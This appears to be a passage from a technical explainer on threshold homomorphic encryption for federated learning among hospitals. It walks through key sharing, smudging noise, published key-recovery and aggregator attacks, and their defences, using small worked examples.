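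Finally, if the clients size their smudging noise for one sum of L ciphertexts, even the full factor of 2⁶⁴ protects the key only when the aggregator computes just the declared sum. Suppose the aggregator replaces one block of the total with its own encryption of zero, multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰. The noise in that block then exceeds the 2⁹⁷ smudging noise, and if the aggregator sees the result after the clients decrypt it, it can calculate the collective key. Clients can't tell from a ciphertext how many additions went into it. A semi-honest aggregator would never make this substitution, so the choice of smudging noise also depends on how much the clients trust the aggregator to follow the protocol.

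## What happens to the key when participants drop out, join or leave?

If the clients split the key into additive shares, one missing client stops the decryption. For example, if ten hospitals are each reachable 95% of the time, independently of one another, all ten are present in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of rounds. In the other 40%, the hospitals that are present can't decrypt the model.

Threshold HE can avoid this by letting any t of the L clients decrypt. If six of the ten hospitals are enough, decryption fails only when five or more are missing, which happens about once in 16,000 rounds. However, a single hospital can no longer block decryption. Any six hospitals that get hold of a ciphertext can read it, even if it contains only one hospital's update, and a thief needs six key shares instead of ten.

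Theft of six shares still looks very unlikely. If each hospital has a 2% chance per year of having its share stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that six are stolen in one year is about one in 80 million. As with copies of a single key, a flaw in software that all ten run would make this much more likely. If such a flaw accounted for a twentieth of each hospital's risk, the chance would be about 0.1%, or 80,000 times higher.

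A thief can also steal shares gradually. If nobody ever changes the shares, the chance that six are stolen over five years is about one in 8,500, even if the thefts are independent.

### Sharing the key without a dealer

Shamir sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides a secret in a random polynomial. With a threshold of two, the polynomial is a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret. Client 1 gets the height of the line at 1, client 2 gets its height at 2, and so on. Any two points determine the line, so any two clients can recover the secret. A single point is consistent with every possible secret, so one client alone learns nothing about it. A threshold of six needs a random polynomial of degree five.

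The clients can do this without a dealer. Each client i draws its own secret skᵢ and publishes its part of the collective public key, as before. It then picks a random line that crosses the axis at skᵢ and privately sends a different point on it to each other client. Each client adds up the points it holds and keeps only the sum. These sums lie on a new line, the sum of all the clients' lines, which crosses the axis at sk₁ + … + sk_L, the collective secret key.

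In the next example, any two of three clients can decrypt. The modulus is 10,007 instead of 10,000 because the clients will have to divide by 2, which is always possible modulo an odd prime.

| | Point for client 1 | Point for client 2 | Point for client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1's line, 3 + 2,000x | 2,003 | 4,003 | 6,003 |
| Client 2's line, 5 + 4,000x | 4,005 | 8,005 | 1,998 |
| Client 3's line, 1 + 1,000x | 1,001 | 2,001 | 3,001 |
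| Sum modulo 10,007 | 7,009 | 4,002 | 995 |

The secrets 3, 5 and 1 add up to a key of 9. Any two of the three clients could recover it by combining their shares. Clients 1 and 2 would compute 2 × 7,009 − 4,002, clients 2 and 3 would compute 3 × 4,002 − 2 × 995, and clients 1 and 3 would compute 3/2 × 7,009 − 1/2 × 995. Each result is 10,016, which is 9 modulo 10,007. The multipliers, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which clients take part.

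Nobody should compute the 9 itself. Instead, client 2 multiplies its share by 3 and client 3 multiplies its share by −2, which gives 1,999 and 8,017. These are additive shares of 9, so the two clients can use them in the ordinary decryption protocol as if the federation had no other members.

Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux (2023), in *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, added this method to the Lattigo library. Each client stores one polynomial, regardless of the number of clients. With 20 clients, a threshold of 14 and n = 8,192, creating a client's secret and its shares took about 22 milliseconds of processor time, and converting a share for decryption took less than 0.1 milliseconds.

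The method needs private channels during setup, because anyone who saw enough of the points could reconstruct the key. Every client must also be present at setup, because each contributes to the key. After that, a client can upload its update and drop out, and the update still counts in the total.

Asharov and colleagues had already suggested Shamir sharing, but in their version the remaining clients reconstruct a missing client's contribution. This permanently exposes the missing client's secret. Afterwards, the clients would have to renew their shares or generate a new key.

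### Why Lagrange coefficients amplify noise

Clients 1 and 3 can use their coefficients only if each knows that the other will answer. If client 1 doesn't know who else will take part, it sends its plain share times c₁, plus noise, and whoever combines the answers multiplies them by the coefficients afterwards. This multiplies the noise too. If client 1's noise is 1, it becomes 3/2 × 1, which is 5,005 modulo 10,007, because 2 × 5,005 = 10,010, which is 3 modulo 10,007. Noise of about half the modulus makes the total unreadable.

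In 2018 Boneh, Gennaro and colleagues avoided this problem by making all the noise a multiple of (L!)², where L is the number of clients and L! is 1 × 2 × … × L. Every denominator divides (L!)², so the result is always a whole number. With three clients, (3!)² is 36, so client 1 would add noise of 36 instead of 1, and multiplying that by 3/2 gives 54, which is harmless.

The factor grows quickly with the number of clients. For ten clients it takes up about 44 bits of the modulus, or about 69 bits in total with room for the largest possible coefficients. A hundred clients would need a total of about 1,580 bits.

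The extra bits did not make the scheme secure either. In 2024 Cho, Kim and Lee, in *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing*, showed that t − 1 colluding clients could recover the whole key. Suppose hospitals 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 collude, and hospital 6 sends them its partial decryption. For this group, hospital 6's Lagrange coefficient is −1,050. The colluders know the message and their own noise, so they subtract both and divide what remains by (10!)². This leaves

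ciphertext noise − 1,050 × hospital 6's smudging noise.

If the ciphertext noise is 15 and the smudging noise is 123,456, the colluders see −129,628,785. Dividing by 1,050 leaves a remainder of 15, which is the ciphertext noise. Making the smudging noise larger doesn't help, because it always appears as a multiple of 1,050. Once the colluders remove the ciphertext noise, they can again solve for the key with linear algebra.

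This example works when the ciphertext noise is between −525 and 525, a narrow range that widens quickly in larger federations. When Cho and colleagues chose random groups from 100 clients with a threshold of 50, the equivalent of 1,050 was typically around 10²¹. Combining the answers of several honest clients widens the range further. Cho and colleagues traced the flaw to a step in the original security proof that left a Lagrange coefficient off one noise term.

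Their own fix is to make the ciphertext noise a multiple of (L!)⁴, where L is the number of clients. This makes the noise 87 bits larger for ten clients. They then showed that the fix fails with existing libraries, which add ciphertexts without refreshing the noise. For three clients, (3!)⁴ is 1,296, and 7,235 × 1,296 is 1 modulo 10,007. An attacker who gets 7,235 copies of an encryption of zero added together can therefore remove the factor, and the original attack works again. Refreshing the noise after every addition would prevent this but would slow almost every application considerably.

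### Choosing the decryptors in advance

Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux avoided these large factors by choosing the decryptors before decryption starts. Each decryptor multiplies its share by its coefficient before adding noise, so the coefficient doesn't multiply the noise. Cryptographers call this the synchronous setting. In the asynchronous setting, clients answer without knowing who else will. Mouchet and colleagues argued that asynchronous decryption may be overkill for encrypted federated learning, where the aggregator can ask who is online.

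If a chosen client crashes before it answers, the aggregator has to pick a replacement, and the others have to decrypt the same total again with new coefficients. Using fresh noise each time would let an attacker average some of the noise away, so the 2023 paper recommends adding a new encryption of zero to the total before each retry.

In 2024, Mouchet, Chatel and colleagues built *Helium*, a full system around this scheme, with a server that picks the decryptors and organises retries. They identified two dangerous cases. In one, a client crashes while sending its partial decryption, restarts, and sends a second version with different noise. In the other, a client answers the same request for two different groups, and anyone can divide out the two coefficients and compare the answers.

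In Helium, each client derives its noise from a stored seed, so repeating a request gives exactly the same answer. For a new group, all the clients use a public seed to re-randomise the ciphertext in the same way. With 30 clients and 40 failures per minute, Helium could multiply an encrypted 512 × 512 matrix by a vector 8.3 times per second.

### The 2026 attack

*On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, January 2026) presents efficient attacks that recover the key from both the 2023 scheme and Helium. According to *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker collects partial decryptions made for different groups, uses them to cancel the smudging noise, and recovers key shares with the Chinese remainder theorem,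 which reconstructs a number from its remainders.

The three-client example shows how smudging can fail. Suppose the encrypted total is (8,604, 3,703). Decrypting it with the key 9 gives 1,903, which represents a total of 19 with noise of 3. Clients 1 and 3 decrypt it. Client 2 does not take part, but it colludes with the aggregator and sees what client 1 sends.

Client 2 knows its own share, the ciphertext and the final total, so it can calculate what client 1's message would have been before smudging for each possible value of the ciphertext noise.

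| Ciphertext noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1's value before smudging | 6,760 | 4,259 | 1,758 | 9,264 | 6,763 |

Client 1 adds smudging noise of 31 and sends 9,295. The only nearby value in the table is 9,264, so the ciphertext noise must be 3 or another number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Smudging noise of 1,000 would not hide this remainder, and it would already be far too large for the total to be recovered correctly.

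The leak comes from fractions. Client 1's coefficient for working with client 3 is 3/2, and its share is half of a value that client 2 can calculate except for the noise. Client 1's answer therefore includes the ciphertext noise multiplied by 3/4. Modulo 10,007, 3/4 is 7,506, so increasing the noise by 1 changes the answer by thousands.

Other groups of decryptors can reveal remainders for other divisors. For example, the remainders after dividing by 4, 9 and 25 together identify any whole number within a known range of 900 values. Once the attacker knows the exact noise, it can solve for the key, 9, as it could from an unrounded CKKS total.

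Helium's precautions don't stop this kind of leak, because the leak can happen without repeating a decryption. Additive sharing among all the clients avoids it, because every coefficient is 1.

### Masks that cancel within the group

Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé also give a repair. Each pair of clients shares secret keys for a pseudorandom function, which turns a key and an input into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. When client i decrypts for a group S, it adds the mask

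rᵢ = Σⱼ [F(kᵢⱼ; S, ct) − F(kⱼᵢ; S, ct)],

where j runs over the group, ct is the ciphertext, F is the function, and kᵢⱼ and kⱼᵢ are the keys that clients i and j share. Every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel when the whole group answers.

In the example, clients 1 and 3 might share a mask of 6,120. Client 1 would send 9,295 + 6,120, which is 5,408 modulo 10,007, and client 3 would subtract 6,120 from its answer. Client 2 can no longer look up client 1's answer in its table. Adding the two masked answers cancels the mask and gives only the total and its noise. If client 3 crashes before answering, client 1's message looks like a random number to everyone else, so the aggregator can safely try another group with a different mask.

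Colin de Verdière and colleagues define two levels of security. At the weaker level, naming the group that will decrypt only makes decryption more efficient, and it is acceptable for t clients outside that group to decrypt. At the stronger level, any other group must learn nothing. The older schemes don't meet even the weaker level, while the masked scheme meets the stronger one.

Masking adds only modest storage and computation. In *Concerning Lattice-Based Cryptography, and other matters*, Passelègue puts the additional key material at 256 × (L − 1) bits per client, which is 288 bytes for ten hospitals. At the thesis's conservative speed estimate, each hospital in a group of six would need about two and a half seconds per round on one processor thread to mask a 16,384,000-weight model, with n = 8,192 and a 120-bit modulus. The published scheme uses a dealer, but the hospitals could agree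 on the masking keys over the private channels they already need for sharing their secrets.

MOSAIC-FL, which appeared six months after the attack, still uses the 2023 scheme through Lattigo and relies on a different defence. Anyone who uses Lattigo's t-out-of-N option should first check that their version masks partial decryptions.

### When nobody knows who will answer

Choosing the group in advance works for ten hospitals, but not everywhere. In *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity*, Chang and Li argue that no one can be sure in advance which clients will respond, because a client may decide the result isn't worth the effort of decrypting, its device may drop off the network, or an attacker may block it.

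In their solution, each client encrypts its partial decryption and its smudging noise separately. Once the aggregator knows which clients have answered, it multiplies the encrypted partial decryptions by the coefficients and adds the noise without multiplying it. Any t clients can then help decrypt the sum, even if they aren't the ones that answered earlier. With 1,000 clients, this was 3.8 to 15.4 times as fast as earlier methods. It adds a second round of messages, and a group of ten hospitals would gain little from it.

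*Asynchronous Lagrange-Based Threshold FHE with Smaller Modulus Overhead* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps one-round asynchronous decryption and shrinks the factors. It gives client i the point xⁱ⁻¹ instead of the number i, where x is the variable in the encryption scheme's polynomials. The differences between such points are much easier to divide by, so a factor of about t replaces (L!)². Tighter bounds on the coefficients save more. Passelègue, a co-author, compares the modulus bits needed for 512 clients.

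| Threshold t | 12 | 256 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh, Gennaro and colleagues' scheme | 7,918 | 9,016 | 8,404 |
| Best earlier alternative | 180 | 640 | 884 |
| New analysis | 81 | 438 | 86 |

In the worst case, where the threshold is half the clients, the main term in the bound grows by less than one bit per client, so ten hospitals would need roughly 8 bits plus smaller terms. A small federation therefore has much less reason to take the synchronous shortcut. The new scheme also no longer requires the ciphertext noise to be a multiple of a special factor, a requirement that Cho and colleagues had used to attack Boneh's scheme.

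When very few clients decrypt, *Revisiting Shamir Secret Sharing for Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) reduces the modulus from a size proportional to the number of clients, N, to about t·log(N/t²) bits, where t is the number of clients needed to decrypt. The formula makes sense only when t is below the square root of N, for example when 16 of 512 clients decrypt. Each of the paper's algorithms finished within 0.2 seconds for 64 clients.

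In *Tulva*, Cini, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) tested that 16-of-512 case. Their design lets anyone convert a ciphertext into one under a separate decryption key, and only that key is shared among the key-holders. For one ciphertext, the conversion took half a second and each key-holder's partial decryption took 3.7 milliseconds, but a large model update fills thousands of ciphertexts. The design does not support CKKS, and it relies on a trusted dealer to create the keys because Cini and colleagues leave joint key generation to future work.

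### Changing the members

A new hospital can start contributing straight away, as it could with independent keys, because encryption needs only the public key. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) uses this to let clients who missed the setup send encrypted updates. But the new hospital can't help decrypt until it has a share of the secret key.

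The current holders can give a new client a share by repeating the sharing step among a different set of clients. In the example, clients 2 and 3 can turn their shares into 1,999 and 8,017, which add up to the key. Each hides its number in a new random line and sends a different point on that line to each member of the new group. If client 4 is joining and client 1 is leaving, the points go to clients 2, 3 and 4, who each add the two they receive. The three then hold shares of the same key on a new line. Nobody has computed the key, and the public key hasn't changed.

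The same procedure can change the threshold. A federation that starts with a threshold of six out of ten and loses five members can't decrypt anything, so it needs to lower t while six holders are still available. The procedure can also refresh the shares of an unchanged group. If the ten hospitals did this every year and deleted their old shares, a thief would have to steal six shares within the same year. If thefts are independent, the five-year risk of the key being stolen would fall from one in 8,500 to about one in 16 million.

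Re-sharing only partly revokes a departed client's access. Client 1's old share can't be combined with the new ones to recover the key, because it isn't on the new line. But the key is the same, so any two old shares still recover it. If client 2 kept its old share, perhaps in a forgotten backup, it and client 1 could decrypt every later round as well as the earlier ones. Without re-sharing, former members' shares stay valid and accumulate. After four hospitals have left a six-of-ten federation, those four need only two current members to read everyone's updates.

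A new key pair protects later rounds from anyone who kept old shares, as it does in a federation that shares a single key. Changing keys adds little overhead in federated averaging, because nothing encrypted in one round has to stay readable in the next.

### A new key every round

MOSAIC-FL repeats the whole setup in every round, including the collective public key and the Shamir shares. Largillier and colleagues introduced this to counter the 2026 attack and describe the overhead as negligible next to training and communication. That is plausible for ten hospitals. With n = 8,192 and a 120-bit modulus, each would send about 1.2 megabytes to set up the new key and 490 megabytes for its encrypted update. Hosseini and colleagues found that setting up once adds less overhead than doing it every round, but they were designing for clients that are often unavailable.

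Changing the key every round gives some of the protection that messaging systems get from changing theirs. If hospitals delete their old shares, a thief who steals six current shares can read only one round, not the whole history. Hospitals that leave automatically lose access to later rounds, and any hospital that is offline during setup sits out that round.

Renewing the key each round is only a partial defence against the 2026 attack. It limits the attacker to the partial decryptions from one round, but in the three-client example, client 2 already learned something about the noise from a single decryption by clients 1 and 3. It would learn more from a retry with a different group in the same round. MOSAIC-FL assumes that participants don't collude, which rules out the example, but protecting against collusion is much of the reason for splitting the key. Masking would stop the leak directly,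 and a federation that already exchanges private messages to renew its key each round could set up the masks at the same time.

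## Can the extra noise be avoided?

Smudging noise takes up most of the modulus. In the earlier example with 32 clients, the modulus grew from 50 bits to 119 to make room for it. The clients need that much smudging noise only because the encrypted total already contains a small amount of noise that they can't remove and that would otherwise give away the key.

In threshold HE, no client knows what that small noise is, because it depends on the collective secret key and on the noise in the public key.

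Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid the extra noise by not using a public key. Each client encrypts under its own secret key, so its ciphertext contains only noise that it drew itself. The client stores that noise and subtracts it at decryption. The method works only for sums and weighted averages, but federated averaging requires no other operations.

### Encrypting under your own key

At setup, each client i draws an ordinary secret key skᵢ. The clients also make shares of zero, which are random-looking polynomials r₁, …, r_L that add up to zero modulo q. To make them, each client draws a separate random polynomial for every other client, sends it over a private channel, and keeps the negative of the sum of those it sent. Client i's share, rᵢ, is the sum of the polynomial it kept and the ones it received.

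With two clients and a modulus of 10,000, client 1 might keep 7,500 and send 2,500 to client 2, while client 2 keeps 3,500 and sends 6,500 to client 1. Client 1's share is then 7,500 + 6,500, which is 4,000 modulo 10,000, and client 2's is 3,500 + 2,500 = 6,000. The two shares add up to zero modulo 10,000.

To encrypt a block of n weights, all the clients compute the same random polynomial a from a common seed. Client i draws small noise eᵢ, stores it, and uploads

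bᵢ = −a·(skᵢ + rᵢ) + eᵢ + Δmᵢ.

A normal ciphertext has two parts, but here the second part would be a, which each client can compute. Each upload is therefore half the usual size at the same modulus.

The aggregator adds the uploads. The shares of zero cancel, which leaves

b = −a·(sk₁ + … + sk_L) + (e₁ + … + e_L) + Δ·(sum of the updates).

To decrypt, client i draws fresh small noise fᵢ and computes

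hᵢ = a·skᵢ − eᵢ + fᵢ.

Adding all the h values to b removes the keys and the old noise:

b + h₁ + … + h_L = Δ·(sum of the updates) + (f₁ + … + f_L).

BFV then rounds this and CKKS divides it, as usual. For a weighted average, each client divides its share of zero by its public weight during setup, so the shares still cancel after the aggregator applies the weights.

The following example uses the same keys and updates as before, with a = 1,234.

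| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Sum modulo 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | 3 | 5 | 8, which nobody computes |
| Share of zero | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Update | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Encryption noise, which the client stores | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ciphertext | 1,499 | 529 | 2,028 |
| Fresh noise | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Decryption value | 3,703 | 6,170 | 9,873 |

Client 1 encrypts 12 as −1,234 × 4,003 + 1 + 1,200, which is 1,499 modulo 10,000. Its decryption value is 1,234 × 3 − 1 + 2 = 3,703. The final sum is 2,028 + 9,873 = 11,901, or 1,901 modulo 10,000, which decodes to 19.

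### Why small noise is enough

The simplest multi-key scheme failed because the aggregator could add a client's partial decryption to that client's own ciphertext. Without the shares of zero, this protocol would fail in the same way. Client 1's ciphertext would be 7,499, and adding 3,703 would give 1,202 modulo 10,000, which decodes to 12. With the shares, the aggregator gets 1,499 + 3,703 = 5,202, which decodes to a meaningless 52. In general it gets

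bᵢ + hᵢ = Δmᵢ − a·rᵢ + fᵢ,

which is an encryption of the update under the key rᵢ. Only the sum over all the clients cancels the r terms.

The collective key is also safe. When the aggregator subtracts the correct total from 1,901, it learns only the sum of the fresh noise, 1, which is independent of the key. Even if an attacker worked out client 1's fresh noise, they would be left with a·sk₁ − e₁, and finding sk₁ from that is as hard as finding it from an ordinary public key.

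Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove security against a semi-honest adversary who controls the aggregator and up to L − 1 of the L clients. For an update of M weights, the adversary's advantage is at most 6·L·⌈M/n⌉ times that of the best attack on RLWE. With 32 clients and 8,000 blocks of n weights, the factor is about 1.5 million, which lowers the proven security level by about 21 bits. The proof introduces this factor by counting ciphertexts one at a time, and no known attack exploits it.

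A client can compute its decryption value before the total exists, because hᵢ doesn't depend on anyone else's update. If the aggregator were allowed to read the totals, each client could send bᵢ + hᵢ in one message, and the protocol would amount to secure aggregation with masks that cancel in the sum. The keys skᵢ keep the total encrypted until the clients choose to decrypt it. To hide the total from the aggregator, the clients send their decryption values privately to one client, which adds its own and decrypts.

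### Never use the same polynomial twice

The clients must use a new polynomial a for every block of weights in every round. Suppose client 1 encrypts 12 in one round and 15 in the next with the same a. With noise of 1 and then 0, it sends 1,499 and 1,798. The term a·(sk₁ + r₁), which hides each message, is the same both times, so it cancels when the aggregator subtracts. The aggregator gets 299, which decodes to 3, and so learns without any key how much the update changed.

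At n = 2,048, a model of 16,384,000 weights uses 8,000 polynomials per round, or 8 million in 1,000 rounds. The clients can easily produce them by feeding the seed and a counter into a pseudorandom function. The polynomials don't need to be secret. The danger is that the counter goes backwards, for example when a hospital restores its training machine from last week's backup, or when the clients restart a failed round with different updates but the old counter.

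A client that resends a decryption value should also keep it exactly the same, as in Helium. If the client added fresh noise each time, someone could average the noise away.

### How much room this saves

If the noise from each of the L clients is at most B, the noise in the decrypted total is at most L·B. For 32 clients and B = 19.2, this bound is about 614, or less than 2¹⁰, compared with about 2⁹⁷ for threshold HE with full smudging.

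The modulus then depends mainly on how precise the result must be. For BFV with messages modulo t, it has to exceed

2t·L·B + t².

With t = 2²¹, the noise term is only about 2³¹ but t² is 2⁴², so the modulus needs about 42 bits. The t² term appears because BFV's scale is q/t rounded down, and a decryption rule that divided by the rounded scale would avoid it. CKKS has no t² term, and with totals between −1 and 1, the same 42 bits give errors of about 2⁻³⁰. Without the smudging noise, CKKS therefore becomes more compact than BFV at a lower precision than it does with the noise.

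Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use a 42-bit modulus with n = 2,048 for both schemes, whereas the threshold versions of these schemes need a 120-bit modulus and n = 8,192. But each client has to store its encryption noise until the round ends, which takes about 16 megabytes for this model at one byte per weight.

The shares of zero and the common polynomial come from a 2023 scheme by Pedrouzo-Ulloa, Boudguiga and colleagues, in which clients also encrypted under their own secret keys. That scheme did not remove the ciphertext noise, so its ciphertexts needed extra room for the noise at decryption.

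### What the protocol can't do

Every client that starts a round has to finish it. If client 2 crashes before uploading, client 1's share of zero does not cancel, and the total is unreadable. The remaining clients then have to make new shares among themselves and encrypt their updates again with a new a. If client 2 crashes after uploading, the total is unreadable without client 2's decryption value.

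A hospital that is absent from the start is less of a problem. Setup takes each client under a second even with 512 clients, so the federation can repeat it every round with whoever is present. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest this for cross-device training, but repeating setup doesn't help when phones drop out mid-round, as they often do.

Restarting a round also creates a privacy risk. Suppose client 2's decryption value was only delayed, and the others have encrypted the same updates again without client 2. When the late value arrives, anyone who can see both totals can subtract one from the other to get client 2's update. Before they start again, the clients should agree that the first attempt is over, and client 2 should discard its value.

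The protocol also can't multiply ciphertexts. If two ciphertexts hold messages m₁ and m₂ with noise e₁ and e₂, the noise in their product is roughly m₁e₂ + m₂e₁. No client knows all four values, so none can subtract that noise. A federation that wants the aggregator to compute a median needs a more general method.

### Why general computation needs large noise

Multiplication also rules out the simplest general fix, adding less smudging noise. *Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Passelègue and Stehlé, 2024) describes an attack that defeats this fix. The attacker submits messages for which the server computes either 0×0 + 0×0 or 1,000×1,000 − 1,000×1,000. Both results are zero, so decrypting them should reveal nothing about which messages the server used. But the noise in the second result is about 1,000 times larger. More terms and larger messages widen the gap, and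 only very large smudging noise can hide it. Adding ciphertexts doesn't cause this problem, because the noise in a sum doesn't depend on the messages.

An earlier scheme by Boudgoust and Scholl used smudging noise that grew only with the number of decryptions. Passelègue and Stehlé constructed a case in which the scheme fails. The attacker requests an encryption of the leading digits of the random part of the ciphertext it wants to read. It then has the system process that encryption so that the noise in the result is close to those digits times the key. This is nearly the value hiding the original message, so the attacker can subtract it. Boudgoust and Scholl later restricted their security claim to attackers who choose all their requests in advance.

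### Letting the server add the noise

Passelègue and Stehlé keep the large noise, but the server adds it and then shrinks the ciphertext before the clients see it. Suppose the modulus is 10,000,000, the scale is 100,000 and the key is 8. The encrypted total is (2,272,719, 3,703,412), which represents 19 with noise of 15.

The server adds noise of 2,318 to the first part, divides both parts by 1,000 and rounds, which gives (2,275, 3,703). The modulus is now 10,000 and the scale is 100. The clients decrypt this as usual and get 2,275 + 8 × 3,703, which is 1,899 modulo 10,000 and decodes to 19. The original noise has shrunk to 0.015. The clients need to add only a little noise, and their partial decryptions have four digits instead of seven.

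The server's noise is necessary because rounding alone would expose the key. Without the noise, the server would send (2,273, 3,703), and the result would be 1,897, which is 3 too low. Most of that error comes from the 412 that rounding dropped from the second part, since 0.412 × 8 is about 3.3. Anyone who knew the 412 could work out the key, 8. The server therefore first adds a fresh encryption of zero, so that nobody else knows which digits it drops, and then rounds at random.

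This makes the server's honesty essential. If the server tells one client what it added and dropped, the two can solve for the key. The clients' own small noise means only that the two need more equations, and a large model provides millions per round. The scheme therefore protects no better than a shared key against a server that colludes with one client. It still protects against theft, because a single stolen share is useless.

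Shortening the partial decryptions cuts a client's uploads by at most a third, because an encrypted update has two polynomials per block and a partial decryption has one. All the clients must take part in decryption, and they still encrypt their updates under the large modulus. To shrink the updates too, clients can encrypt them with a compact conventional cipher and have the server convert them, as in the PASTA system described earlier, but this gives the server much more work.

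The security proof treats the secret key's length as a vector as public, so keeping it secret in practice can only help. *Low Communication Threshold FHE from Standard (Module-)LWE* (Okada, 2026) addresses this with a version based on standard assumptions, including for the structured form of LWE that uses polynomials.

### Rounding without a trusted server

In *Threshold FHE with Short Decryption Shares without a Semi-trusted Server* (Okada and Takagi, 2026), each client computes its partial decryption under the large modulus, adds large noise, and rounds the result itself just before sending it.

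With the same encrypted total, client 1 multiplies 3,703,412 by its share of 3 and adds noise of 2,318, which gives 1,112,554 modulo 10,000,000. It rounds this to the nearest thousand and sends 1,113. Client 2 uses its share of 5 and noise of −1,204 to get 8,515,856, and sends 8,516. Adding these to the rounded first part, 2,273, gives 11,902, or 1,902 modulo 10,000, which decodes to 19. Rounding can't weaken the protection here, because anyone who saw the longer numbers could have rounded them.

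Okada and Takagi offer two versions of a scheme in which any T of N clients can decrypt and no server has to be honest. The first improves on the scheme of Boneh, Gennaro and colleagues, but its shares grow roughly as N^4.3, so doubling the number of clients makes them about 20 times larger. The second uses Shamir sharing, which removes that growth. Both versions shorten only the clients' messages, since the large noise still takes up room in the ciphertexts and the clients still compute with it.

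### Removing the noise together

The clients can also use secure multiparty computation, which lets them compute on secret-shared values without revealing them. They calculate the noise in shared form and subtract it instead of hiding it. *Ajax* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called "mask-then-open".

In the earlier threshold example, the encrypted total is (2,291, 3,703), the key shares are 3 and 5, and the scale is 100. The unrounded result is 1,915, which represents 19 with noise of 15. Client 1 computes 3 × 3,703, and client 2 computes 2,291 + 5 × 3,703, which give 1,109 and 806 modulo 10,000. These are additive shares of 1,915.

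1. Each client keeps the last two digits of its number. The results, 9 and 6, are shares of the noise modulo 100.
2. The clients have prepared shares of a random mask, 21, that neither of them knows. Client 1 holds 5,210 and client 2 holds 4,811, which add up to 21 modulo 10,000. Their last two digits, 10 and 11, are shares of the same mask modulo 100.
3. Client 1 reveals 9 + 10 = 19 and client 2 reveals 6 + 11 = 17. The sum is 36, the noise plus the mask. Because the mask is random, 36 gives nothing away about the noise.
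4. Client 1 computes 36 − 5,210 and client 2 computes −4,811. These are shares of the noise, 15, modulo 10,000.
5. Each client subtracts its share of the noise from its original number, which leaves 6,283 and 5,617. These add up to exactly 1,900 modulo 10,000.

The clients see the total with no noise at all, so there is no equation to solve for the key.

The mask lies between −50 and 49, and decryption fails if adding the noise pushes it out of that range. With a mask of 37, the masked noise would be 52, which the clients would read as −48, and the total would come out as 20. The chance of this is the size of the noise divided by the scale. Hu and colleagues set this chance at around one in a billion per number. Over 1,000 rounds with 16,384,000 weights, about 15 numbers would be wrong, each by the smallest possible unit. These errors would barely affect the model, but each reveals something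 about the noise. To make errors rarer, a federation would need a larger scale, which uses up some of the modulus the federation saved.

Any t + 1 of the n parties can decrypt, and the protocol is secure if up to t parties collude but follow the rules. Generating the key requires an honest majority, which also lets each party add less noise to the public key because the honest parties' noise is enough for security. With 21 parties, of which up to 10 are corrupt, the total noise variance is about twice that of a single key instead of 21 times.

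Preparing the masks takes most of the time. When two parties decrypted on a fast local network, each number took 0.9 milliseconds, only 0.003 of it after the ciphertext arrived. At that rate, a 16,384,000-weight model would need about four hours of preparation per round and under a minute of decryption. Packing doesn't shorten the preparation, because every weight needs its own mask. Hu and colleagues estimate that smudging at the same level of security would use the same decryption traffic and one round of messages instead of two. The main advantage of their method is that it allows a smaller modulus, which speeds up computation on the ciphertexts.

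The protocols in *Efficient MPC-Based Modulus Conversion for Threshold FHE Decryption* (Damgård, Kolby and colleagues, 2026) need much less preparation. They convert shares modulo one number directly into shares modulo another, without splitting the value into bits. They take a small, constant number of communication rounds and remain secure even if some parties break the rules. For BFV with a 64-bit modulus, they need 63 bits of prepared randomness, compared with about 17,000 for an earlier protocol based on joint rounding in *High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption* (Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues, 2025). If those figures apply to each decrypted number, the model above would need about 130 megabytes of prepared randomness per round instead of 35 gigabytes.

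## What if the server or a key-holder cheats?

Most of the schemes so far have security proofs for semi-honest parties. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, prove that their threshold protocol protects the updates through a whole training run, but only against colluders who follow the protocol, and a dishonest aggregator can defeat such a protocol by sending one false message.

### Asking for the wrong decryption

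In the threshold example, the clients' key shares were 3 and 5, the encrypted total was (2,291, 3,703), and client 1's own ciphertext was (1,331, 1,234). Suppose the aggregator sends both clients 1,234 instead of 3,703 and claims that it comes from the total. Client 1 returns 3 × 1,234 + 2 = 3,704, and client 2 returns 5 × 1,234 − 1 = 6,169. The aggregator adds both to 1,331 and gets 11,204, or 1,204 modulo 10,000, which decodes to client 1's update, 12.

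Splitting the key doesn't prevent an isolation attack, because every key-holder cooperates in the decryption. Smudging noise doesn't prevent it either, because it hides the key, not the message. If the clients switch results to a key that the aggregator lacks, the aggregator needs one client to give it the decrypted result.

In a replay attack, the aggregator reuses old ciphertexts, which stay valid until the key changes. *DeTrust-FL* (2022) describes a case with four active clients, in which the aggregator combines client 1's new ciphertext with the other three clients' old ones. If the earlier updates were 12, 7, 9 and 4, totalling 32, and client 1's new update is 15, the false total is 15 + 7 + 9 + 4 = 35, so the aggregator learns that client 1's update rose by 3. The false total looks like an ordinary model, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack. Changing the key every round, as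 MOSAIC-FL does, stops replays from earlier rounds but not isolation.

### What a key-holder has to check

A proposition in *HE-OFT* shows that the easiest defence, examining the ciphertext, does not work. Any efficient test accepts an encrypted total and one client's encrypted update about equally often, so a client that always helps to decrypt the real total will also help to decrypt an individual update passed off as the total. Key-holders need to check where the ciphertext came from, as described below.

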